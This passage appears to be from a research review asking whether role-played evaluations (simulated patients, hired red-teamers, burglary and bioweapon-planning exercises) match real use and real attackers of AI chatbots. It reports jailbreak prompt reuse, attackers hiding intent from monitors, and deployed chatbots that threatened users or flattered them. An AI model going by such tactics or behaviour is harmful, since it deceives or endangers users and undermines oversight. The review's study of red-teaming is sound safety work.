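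Even so, two patients turned out to want to discuss something other than the reason they had given the clinic, which actors do only if it is written into the case. One wanted to discuss pregnancy and the other mental health. The researchers had to exclude both partway through because of the mismatch.

The evidence closest to ordinary use comes from *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. Patients varied widely in how they communicated and what emotions they expressed. Matos and colleagues used this analysis to build a simulator that controls a patient's medical facts, emotional state, strategy and style separately. When they tested four language models with five personas, the patient's communication style significantly changed how urgent the models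 judged the case to be. A test that uses only calm and articulate actors would miss such errors.

Fifteen people who tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Like doctors' failure to spot actors posing as patients, this shows that the performance is believable, but not that a chatbot would make the same mistakes with the simulated patients as with real ones.

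### Which way does acting bias the results?

A language model playing a cooperative patient probably makes a chatbot look better than it would with real patients. As a simulated patient, GPT-4o did much better with the chatbots than Bean and colleagues' human participants did, and Fajardo V. and colleagues criticise earlier simulated patients for revealing key information too early. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini as the doctor. The simulated patient first disclosed everything, then withheld some information, and later spoke in a more varied and less orderly way. Diagnostic accuracy fell with each change. The designers decided what counted as realistic, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about real patients. The bias also depended on the measure, because the chatbot's ratings for clarity and empathy rose when the patient became harder to follow.

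It is unknown whether healthy people acting from a script make chatbots look better or worse than real patients would. The script gives them a clear account of the symptoms in plain language, which a patient has to put together alone and perhaps while frightened. This would make chatbots look better. But role-players can misread the script, cannot answer questions it doesn't cover, and lose nothing if they are wrong, all of which would make chatbots look worse. Meczner suspects that testers make more mistakes than patients because they are not reporting their own symptoms, but did not test this with patients.

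Only one of the two losses in Bean and colleagues' experiment has support from people who were ill. The Würzburg experiment and the Fitbit study both suggest that sick people, too, leave out information a chatbot needs. The larger loss, in which participants had a correct suggestion on the screen but left it out of their answer, has no such support. Breda and colleagues and Brodeur and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what the patients concluded from it. Real illness seems most likely to change behaviour at this step, since a patient has much more reason than a paid participant to find out which suggestion is right.

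## Do people hired to attack a model behave like real attackers?

Most people hired to attack a chatbot have never run a scam or broken into a network, so they can't draw on experience the way anyone playing a patient can draw on having been ill. They have to guess what a real attacker wants and how hard one would try. Their guesses are difficult to check because real attackers rarely volunteer for studies and AI companies can describe only the attackers they detect.

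### Who the hired attackers are

The best-documented workforce attacked Anthropic's models for the 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Ganguli and colleagues hired 324 people in the United States, 307 of them mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

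Of these workers, 115 answered a demographic survey. About half were women, around four in five were white, and none gave an age under 25. Roughly two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether attacks differed by demographic group.

About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The data therefore reflect the habits of far fewer than 324 people. The effective sample size, 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is worker i's share of the attacks, gives the number of equally active people who would be as informative as the actual group. It is about 77 if activity was equal within the busy group and within the rest, and lower if it was not.

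Some of those habits came from the pay. For example, some workers wrote one sentence asking for an insult and then swapped in a new target each time, which let them finish more sets an hour. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. When the researchers adjusted for differences in skill and activity, their comparisons between models did not change. Differences among workers seem to be less of a problem for ranking models than for discovering what kinds of attack exist.

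Public contests attract different people from those hired to attack models. At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, more than 2,000 attendees volunteered to attack models from eight companies in 50-minute sessions, competing for points on a leaderboard. This format rewarded attacks that worked quickly.

Companies also use specialists. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes outside experts who join particular projects, such as members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, as well as in-house security teams and people who report flaws for a reward. A chemist can judge whether a dangerous answer is correct, which Ganguli and colleagues were not sure their crowdworkers could do. But someone can know chemistry without knowing how a person planning a crime would go about it.

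Many professional red-teamers are new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had under a year's experience. One man, who worked for a firm that tests other companies' systems, said the firm recruits "high-quality users" and places them among its professional red-teamers as potential attackers, specifically to be disruptive.

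One interviewee described a firm that picks people because they are good at causing trouble, then tells them to cause it. This is a sensible way to bring in people who know how the product's users type and what they want from it, but the people picked are neither typical users nor attackers acting for their own reasons. No other interviewee described the practice, so it's unclear how common it is.

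### What they want and what they can lose

A fraudster keeps going while the likely profit justifies the effort and risk, but hired attackers stop for other reasons. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees belonged to a four-person team that checked a social media company's AI-written comments against a fixed list of keywords and didn't discuss harms beyond the list. Another said his managers had angrily ordered his team to halt its attacks because "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win".

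Hired attackers also tend to want the model to be made safer. Many of Anthropic's crowdworkers felt they were helping to make AI less harmful, and a red-teamer in China said he found his job meaningful because he was not using the technology to steal or break the law. Such people may be very thorough, but they are probably reluctant to type some things.

Acting the part can also be distressing. A tester might have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist to see whether a model will produce racist propaganda. Pendse and colleagues cite earlier reports of red-teamers suffering guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. They also compare red-teamers with content moderators, soldiers and people who gave electric shocks to a virtual character. This strain could lead testers to avoid the worst topics or give up early, but Pendse and colleagues focused on testers' health and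 did not measure whether the strain changes their attacks.

Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly enjoyed the task, perhaps because the instructions encouraged them to choose only topics within their risk tolerance. Reviewers labelled 1,000 of the workers' attacks by topic, and child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common labels. Workers may have chosen these topics less often because they fell outside their risk tolerance, or because they thought the attacks were unlikely to work.

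Coworkers may inhibit testers too. Ren and colleagues interviewed a woman who said she felt slightly uncomfortable when a male coworker presented pornographic test material to the team. Someone in her position might leave out an attack because the whole office would later read it, which an anonymous attacker doesn't have to worry about.

Hired attackers don't need to fear being caught, so they have less reason than real ones to hide what they want. This matters most when a company is testing its monitoring. If real attackers disguise their purpose and hired ones don't, the monitor will catch a larger share of the hired ones, and the test will overstate how well the monitor works.

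### Attackers the companies caught

The first broad studies of real misuse relied on press reports. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) reviewed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved no sophisticated attack on a model. People used features available to anyone, for example to impersonate someone or produce fake content in bulk, usually to sway opinion or make money.

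Companies described similar behaviour in 2025. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) found that government-backed hackers mostly used its Gemini model to save time on research, translation and coding. When they tried to get round its safeguards, they tended to use simple methods or prompts others had published. In June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, including a job scam probably run from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines and covert influence campaigns. In October, OpenAI reported that attackers were adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. One organised crime network had tried to use AI to make its scams more efficient and error-free.

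Real attackers' aims had changed little by February 2026. The contents page of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists three entries on scams, four on covert influence operations and one on "virtual targeting". Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to make a chatbot say something shocking, which was not the main aim in any of these cases. A romance scammer needs warm, fluent messages, and a judge who read only one such message would not count it as a failure by the chatbot. Red-teamers practise overcoming refusals, but a model has little reason to refuse much of what these attackers request.

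Real attackers also have resources that hired ones usually lack. OpenAI reports that real attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and that some use different companies' models for different stages of an operation. They can also be persistent. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, mostly sent one to four messages per conversation, to one model, before moving on to another topic.

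Some recent attackers are much more ambitious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the cases include an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who built tools to exploit security flaws. It adds that AI has removed the skill advantage government hackers once had over lone criminals.

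Anthropic came to a similar conclusion after analysing 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. High-risk attackers no longer stood out by their technical skill but by how they coordinated the work. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI to make malware or other attack tools. None of the crowdworkers' attacks in 2022 had involved writing code. This contrast exaggerates the difference between hired and real attackers, because models were much worse at programming in 2022 and Anthropic had selected the 832 accounts for cyber misuse. But it also shows how quickly a picture of the typical attacker goes out of date, since a red team that copied the low-effort misuse of 2023 would not represent the most dangerous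 attackers of 2026 well.

The companies' reports are all limited to attackers who were caught. Suppose a quarter of a service's attackers are careful and the rest are crude, and the company catches 10% of the careful ones and 60% of the crude ones. Careful attackers would then make up only about 5% of those it catches. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real detection rates.

Companies then choose which cases to publish. In its August report, Anthropic (2025) said its investigators look into sophisticated real-world cases. Detection probably favours clumsy or very active attackers, while publication favours striking cases, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Companies also count accounts rather than people, and one person can have several accounts.

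### Burglars in a virtual street

Criminologists have had more success recruiting offenders. In their burglary studies, burglars and other people received the same instructions and carried out the same simulated crime. This makes the studies the closest test outside AI research of whether instructions can make up for a lack of experience.

*New methods for examining expertise in burglars in natural and simulated environments*, by Nee, White and colleagues, was the pilot. It compared six former burglars, who had each committed several hundred burglaries, with six postgraduate students. Wearing head-mounted cameras, they all "burgled" a real house lent by the police, touching whatever they would have stolen. They also burgled a simple computer model of the same house. In both versions, every burglar entered at the back, while every student used the front door, in full view of the street. The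 burglars were also wary of an unusual room full of recording equipment and took five items from it in total, compared with the students' 26.

In *Learning on the job*, Nee, van Gelder and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger version with 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 prisoners who had committed other crimes and 55 non-offenders recruited in poorer areas of Portsmouth. Each participant explored a virtual row of five houses on a laptop, chose one and burgled it. The researchers told everyone to treat it as a real burglary, take as long as they would in real life and remember that the police might come.

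| | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Time in the house | 8.3 min | 8.5 min | 6.7 min |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of items taken | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |

The groups differed most clearly in which house they chose. Burglars picked end houses, which are easier to get into and out of, far more often than the other prisoners or the non-offenders did. Those two groups chose much alike, so the difference came from experience of burglary rather than of crime in general. By the same reasoning, a former hacker may be no better than anyone else at playing a romance scammer.

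Once inside, burglars spent more time upstairs, where the bedrooms were, than downstairs, while the other groups split their time about equally. About a quarter of the burglars found the most valuable small items, hidden in a filing cabinet, compared with about one in nine non-offenders. Burglars took smaller and lighter things than non-offenders, who chose large, obvious objects such as televisions.

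The total value of the goods showed none of this. Non-offenders took goods worth slightly more than the burglars did, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation let people carry off as much as they liked in repeated trips to the hallway, so it rewarded behaviour that would be foolish in a real burglary. Attack success rates have a similar weakness, because two red teams can score the same with very different methods, and one of them may be collecting outputs that no criminal would want.

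Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The perfect split between front and back doors in the pilot shrank to 52% against 31% in the larger study. Nee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the three groups' choice of entrance, but their test statistic of 5.19, with two degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.07. They also decided who counted as an experienced burglar partly from what the men said during the virtual burglary, so a man who talked knowledgeably about back doors while walking to one was more likely to be put in the burglar group. This could have widened the differences between groups.

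The burglars were role-playing too, so the study shows that experience affects how people act out a crime, but not that burglars behaved as they would on a real street, where they might be drunk, in a hurry or with a friend. On a discomfort scale from 1 (completely comfortable) to 10, the burglars averaged 5.2 and the non-offenders 2.5. Nee and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation brought back the context of the crime for the prisoners. But re-enacting a crime for researchers in a prison might be uncomfortable in itself, and the other prisoners, who had no burglaries to remember, were nearly as uncomfortable, at 4.7.

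### Planning an attack that nobody could carry out

Burglary is common enough for researchers to find experienced burglars. For the gravest crimes, there are hardly any offenders to recruit, and no ethical study could let a role-player carry out the crime. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) faced both limits in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study at RAND, a US research organisation, of whether the chatbots of summer 2023 would help a malicious group plan a biological attack. A database they consulted lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the previous 50 years.

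Each team of three researchers played one of four groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each member could work for up to 80 hours over seven weeks. For each group, one team had only the internet, while two also had a chatbot. Three extra teams, all with a chatbot, tested different backgrounds. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or chatbots, and one was highly experienced with chatbots but not with biology or operations. Experts then scored each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

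Among the 12 main teams, those with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference well within what chance could produce. With so few teams, the exercise could have detected only a difference of about one point or more. The chatbots are long out of date, so we can't draw conclusions about current models from the result, but the design is still useful for understanding what this kind of role-play can and can't achieve.

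The teams had far more time than most hired attackers, and they worked towards a goal instead of collecting bad replies. But they could use only English-language sources, and no printed material or dark web sites, which are restrictions a real group would ignore. Mouton and colleagues explain these rules as a way to keep the teams comparable, not as an ethical safeguard. Each chatbot team was also assigned only one model, and when it refused to answer, teams often went back to searching the web. A real group could have tried another company's model.

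The main ethical limit was that the exercise stopped at a written plan. Nobody did laboratory work, so no team could ask the chatbot why a step had failed. If a chatbot is most useful for solving problems as they come up, an exercise that ends with planning will underestimate how much it helps.

Some of the players did not fully accept their roles. One team used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. A group that had chosen the goal itself would be very unlikely to do that. This was the internet-only team for that scenario, and its plan scored worse than those of both chatbot teams, so its reluctance may have made the chatbots look better. On average, chatbot teams scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams, and the gap grows to 0.56 points when that scenario is excluded. Other teams chose more modest goals because they thought the assigned ones were unachievable,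 and some had competing deadlines at work.

A team's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The chatbot specialists got the highest score of all 15 teams, and the two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last. The specialists owed their score mainly to careful reading of published research rather than to the chatbot. The scoring also favored them, because only four experts judged their plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues accept that their players may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, and that someone with more time, skill, resources or motivation might have got more out of a chatbot.

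### Does a good attacker need to be a typical one?

Red-team organisers have a good answer to many of these criticisms. They often want to know the worst an attacker could do, and for that purpose a hired attacker only has to be at least as capable as any real one. If such an attacker fails after a long attempt, the organisers needn't worry that real attackers behave differently.

If a hired attacker is at least as likely as the most capable real attacker to get a certain kind of harmful help from a model, then any upper limit on the hired attacker's chance of success also applies to the real one's. The test itself can't show that this condition holds, so organisers have to establish it separately. Hired attackers need as much skill and time, as many accounts and as good a choice of other tools as real attackers, and they have to pursue the same harm and really try to achieve it.

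Organisers can make r ≤ h more plausible by giving hired attackers advantages. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two replies to every message and picked the more harmful one. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But the crowdworkers' results still weren't an upper bound, because Anthropic's staff, testing the models informally, found successful types of attack that didn't appear anywhere in the released data.

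The argument works best when capable, well-equipped testers seriously attempt a specific harm and fail. If they succeed, it's unclear whether weaker attackers could too. Even a failure may set only a loose limit on an attacker's chance of success. None of the 11 RAND teams with a chatbot produced a plan the experts rated satisfactory. If those teams were independent and equally able, that result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 24% for teams like them, since 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. Limiting the total number of successes would also require knowing how many attackers there are.

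In some tests, using a stronger attacker doesn't give an upper bound on the risk from real attackers. When a company tests its monitoring, a brilliant tester who makes no effort to hide may be easier to catch than a mediocre criminal who does. The bound also fails for misuse that takes no skill. If a model will write scam messages for anyone who asks, a test of how well experts can break its safeguards doesn't limit how much damage those messages could do.

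The argument also fails when the goal is to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it, as RAND's was. Someone whose plan would score 8 out of 9 without a chatbot can gain at most 1 point from using one, while someone who would score 2 could gain up to 7. Testing only experts may therefore underestimate how much a model helps beginners. RAND's two inexperienced teams most resembled the people who might gain most, but both had a chatbot, so nobody knows how they would have done without one.

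## Do assigned red-teamers find the same failures as ordinary use?

A red team that behaves unlike any real user can still produce a useful list of faults, as long as those faults matter once the public is using the system. The faults it lists depend heavily on what the organisers ask for.

### What the instructions bring out

Feffer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Some were limited to a single area, such as medicine, while others covered any harmful behaviour. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have little in common.

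Feffer and colleagues took instructions written for people from five real exercises. A language model rewrote each exercise's instructions for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them automatically against five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a result the researchers could analyse.

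| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples: included / not included | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| Definition of the harm: included / not included | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Description of the harm: broad / narrower / very specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of attacks. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. Those comparisons therefore rest on five documents, and any other difference between them could explain the result.

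Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition may lower a language model's success by triggering a safety refusal, whereas a person might use the definition to target attacks better. Effects that depend on the target seem more likely to carry over to people. Against one well-defended model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they named a specific grave harm. Human testers will probably also fail more often when they try to elicit the harms a model is best defended against.

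The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and the choice of target model by a factor of 1.31. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Even so, when a team finds few failures of one kind, that result reflects its instructions as well as the model.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 paid participants to hold six conversations each with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something controversial in the participant's community. People tended to ask about popular culture, recipes and travel when they could choose any topic, and about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for controversy. Of 22 common topics, only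 climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation. Differences between people can't explain these links, because nearly everyone held all three types.

The one-sentence instructions changed both what people talked about and which models they preferred. A small open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in free ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. These rankings came from ratings of how good each reply was, not counts of harmful replies, and nobody had asked the participants to attack the models.

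### Three red teams and a set of complaints

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared red-team conversations directly with failures that users had reported. They first had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation had its own instructions, which specified a rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, in some cases, a demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose the topic.

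Weidinger and colleagues compared these conversations with attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers, attacks from the 2023 DEF CON contest, and conversations from 2023 that users of a commercial chatbot had flagged because the chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to sort them into 20 groups by content. The table gives shares calculated from their counts, with some groups combined.

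| Content | Flagged by users | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON contest | STAR red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Crime and help with malicious acts | 2.1% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
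| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3.4% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender bias and racism | 3.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 41.7% |

Almost half of the flagged conversations involved advice, software and images, or requests that the chatbot could not answer. These categories made up at most 1.3% of any red team's conversations.

The red teams also differed greatly from one another. Overlap between two sources can be measured by taking the smaller of their shares in each of the 20 groups and adding these up, so that two identical mixes score 100%. Anthropic's crowdworkers overlapped with the flagged conversations by 30%, STAR by 31% and DEF CON by 45%. The red teams overlapped with each other by 34% to 41%, so they were about as different from one another as they were from the users. If pretending to be an attacker were the main reason red teams differed from users, the red teams should have resembled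 each other more.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The sources involved different models. Users of the commercial chatbot could upload files but STAR's red-teamers could not, so the red-teamers could not have encountered some of the users' problems. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that differences in writing style may have influenced the sorting.

Conversations flagged by users also capture only some kinds of failure. Someone who asks for a scam letter and gets a good one has no reason to complain, so complaints will understate misuse. Red teams usually count a refusal as correct behavior, but a user who asked an innocent question counts it as a fault. Much of the gap between what red teams find and what users report comes from this disagreement about what a failure is, which more convincing role-play wouldn't resolve.

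STAR also tested whether detailed instructions narrow the search. Weidinger and colleagues concluded that looser instructions had not produced broader coverage, because people who could choose freely concentrated on a few subjects anyway. Their counts mostly support this. The effective number of groups, calculated like the effective number of crowdworkers in the last section, is about 7 for STAR, 8 for Anthropic and 10 for DEF CON. STAR was slightly the narrowest, but its organisers had deliberately focused it on hate speech and stereotypes.

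Red-teamers who belonged to the demographic group targeted in their attacks got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, a gap that could be due to chance. Group membership mattered more when people judged the results. Members of the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, while outsiders said so in 41%.

### What people do when nobody has asked them to attack

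Complaints show only what users disliked. Logs of whole conversations show more, although the large public ones date from 2023 and 2024 and don't reflect how people use current systems. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations from some 200,000 IP addresses. Users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Two automatic tools for detecting toxic text flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of users' messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic. If the tools missed toxic messages independently and raised no false alarms, the true share of toxic messages would be about 8.1 × 6.1 ÷ 3.7, or 13%. It would be higher if both tools tended to miss the same subtle cases, and lower if many of the flags were wrong.

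One of the tools also sorted messages by type, and 88.5% of those it flagged were sexual. Explicit and creative writing made up 16% of the Anthropic sample that Weidinger and colleagues sorted. The crowdworkers had therefore found the most common kind of misuse in WildChat, but it made up a much smaller share of their sample.

The log's users were not a typical group, since the service was free and needed no account, which would attract people who didn't want their names linked to what they wrote. In a similar log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same tool flagged half as large a share of messages, 3.1% in a small sample. Kirk and colleagues put the toxic share of PRISM at 0.06%, even though a third of its conversations were meant to be controversial. They may have measured toxicity differently, but a difference this large suggests that people write differently when a researcher is paying them and keeping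 a profile of them. The variation between datasets also means that no single log gives the true rate for ordinary use.

Organic users who tried to get round the chatbot's safeguards often copied prompts that other people had written. Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent ready-made prompts. One appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Depending on the prompt, between 16% and 71% of the attempts drew a toxic reply. A red team rewarded for new discoveries has little reason to keep reusing a well-known prompt, but ordinary users' repeated use of such prompts may account for much of the harm in practice.

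Other users were more inventive. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched the same two logs for prompts that seemed designed to get past safeguards, and used GPT-4 to list the tactics in each. It found an average of 6.3 tactics per prompt, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Anthropic's public safety-training data, including tactics that nobody had systematically documented.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers kept only logged prompts that had drawn a harmful reply from another model, which favours elaborate prompts. A more useful result is that a program combining tactics from the logs found up to 4.6 times as many distinct successful attacks as existing automated methods, so ordinary users had come up with tactics that those methods lacked. Because the comparison was with programs, it doesn't show that hired red-teamers would have missed those tactics.

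Another way to compare two kinds of data is to train a detector on one and test it on the other. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 messages that people had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% were toxic, and 1.75% were attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text. The researchers then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on the real messages.

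| Training data | Overall score (F1, out of 100) | Share of trick messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot messages | 72.1 | 83.5% |
| Abuse aimed at earlier conversational systems | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| Six older collections combined | 42.7 | 5.1% |

The F1 score combines the share of toxic messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Training on the real messages was bound to give some advantage, because they came from the same website and the same two weeks as the test messages. But the gap for trick messages is very large, and adding more of the older kind of data did not close it. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the same tool on WildChat, which is another reason to think their figures are too low.

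None of the older collections consisted of attacks by hired red-teamers, and Lin and colleagues did not test whether a detector trained on real messages could recognise those written by a red team. Their experiment therefore supports only the general point that a detector can fail badly on a kind of conversation missing from its training. Kaur's more recent comparison found that two well-known sets of test prompts had little in common with real queries, which suggests that the risk applies to red-team data too.

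### The same application, tested three ways

Comparisons between datasets can't separate the effect of the testers from that of the system they tested. NIST's ARIA programme, the source of the television, meal and travel tasks, avoids this problem by testing each application in three ways, with a fixed list of prompts, with red-teamers and with field testers. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) summarises the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

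NIST published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means more risk. Each application had a different task, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red team | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

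Each application did worst on a different type of test. Application C, for example, got its worst score on eight prepared questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Running only one type of test would have given a misleading picture of at least one application.

The overall scores combine annotators' answers with questionnaires filled in by the people who held the conversations, and red-teamers and field testers answered different questions. A fairer comparison uses the annotators' scores for whether the application had broken its guardrails, which cover both groups' conversations. The red team's scores were higher for all three applications, at 3.87 against 3.42 for travel, 5.40 against 3.26 for television and 4.24 against 2.50 for meals.

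Application B nevertheless got a worse overall score from field testing, because the field testers gave it poor ratings of 5.00 each for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. They gave it a perfect 0 for revealing spoilers. The red-teamers had shown that the application's guardrails could fail, while the people who tried to use it normally saw no such failure but did not find it very helpful.

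These results illustrate how tests can disagree but don't establish how often they do. NIST's annotators labelled 508 conversations in the whole pilot, at most about 24 on average for each combination of application and test. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, warns against ranking models by score because the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty.

Field testers also differ from ordinary users. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that field testing can reveal what happens when a feature reaches the public, partly because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will type. It also recommends a controlled, protected environment, which is sensible but removes some of the conditions of ordinary use.

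### Faults that appeared after release

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to early users in February 2023. Within days they were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

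That was too pessimistic. Shortly afterwards, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and said that about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 natural conversations would include about ten that long. Testers could also have talked to the chatbot for two hours, as Roose did. He was a journalist, not a typical user, and he deliberately steered the conversation towards any hidden wishes the chatbot might express. This was close to red teaming, except that he had no list of forbidden outputs to look for.

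In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and began withdrawing it within days. The case suggests that organic users are not always better at finding faults. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no formal test for flattery, and it went ahead because the other tests and the users' reactions were good.

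So hired testers noticed something that the trial with real users had not revealed. Flattery is hard to detect from users' ratings because the person being flattered often enjoys it. It may also be hard to detect through role-play, because a tester with an invented business plan has no savings to lose and may not care whether the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. OpenAI's testers apparently noticed the change without needing to role-play, because they knew how earlier versions had behaved.

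In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards worked less well in long conversations than in short ones, because parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might respond properly to a worrying message at first but badly after many more messages.

Many tests could not have found this because they stop too early. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 19 of them worked only with single exchanges. Most of the 22 were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so companies may test longer conversations more often. Single exchanges are easy to collect and score, which makes them attractive to anyone who needs thousands.

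Red-teamers can hold long conversations if the organisers want them to. Conversations in STAR averaged 16.4 turns, while only 3.7% of those in WildChat went beyond 10. Even if STAR's average counts the chatbot's replies as separate turns, its red-teamers talked for much longer than most ordinary users. But a long attack on one rule may miss faults that develop when someone returns to a conversation every evening, as the subject drifts and they reveal more about their life.

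### Would more testers have found them?

Public use can reveal rare faults that red-teamers miss because it involves many more conversations. Suppose a fault appears once in every 100,000 ordinary conversations. A team that holds 10,000 perfectly lifelike conversations has a chance of 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10%, of seeing it at least once. A service with ten million conversations a day would average about 100 cases on the first day. Missing this fault is therefore no evidence that the testers behaved unnaturally.

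Missing a common failure is better evidence about the testers or their instructions than missing a rare one. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the complaints in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, so a small team asked to seek ordinary advice would have produced plenty of such conversations. Ten times as many red-teamers with the original instructions would still have spent nearly all their time on other subjects. Bing's long sessions were uncommon, but not nearly rare enough for the amount of testing to explain why the problem was missed.

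Test results can also go out of date, because a test covers one version of a system, and both the system and its users change. In WildChat's first two months, the tools flagged a larger share of the chatbot's replies than of the users' messages. After OpenAI updated the model in June 2023, the share of flagged replies fell sharply. GPT-4o's flattery came with an update, so even a perfect test a month earlier would not have found it.

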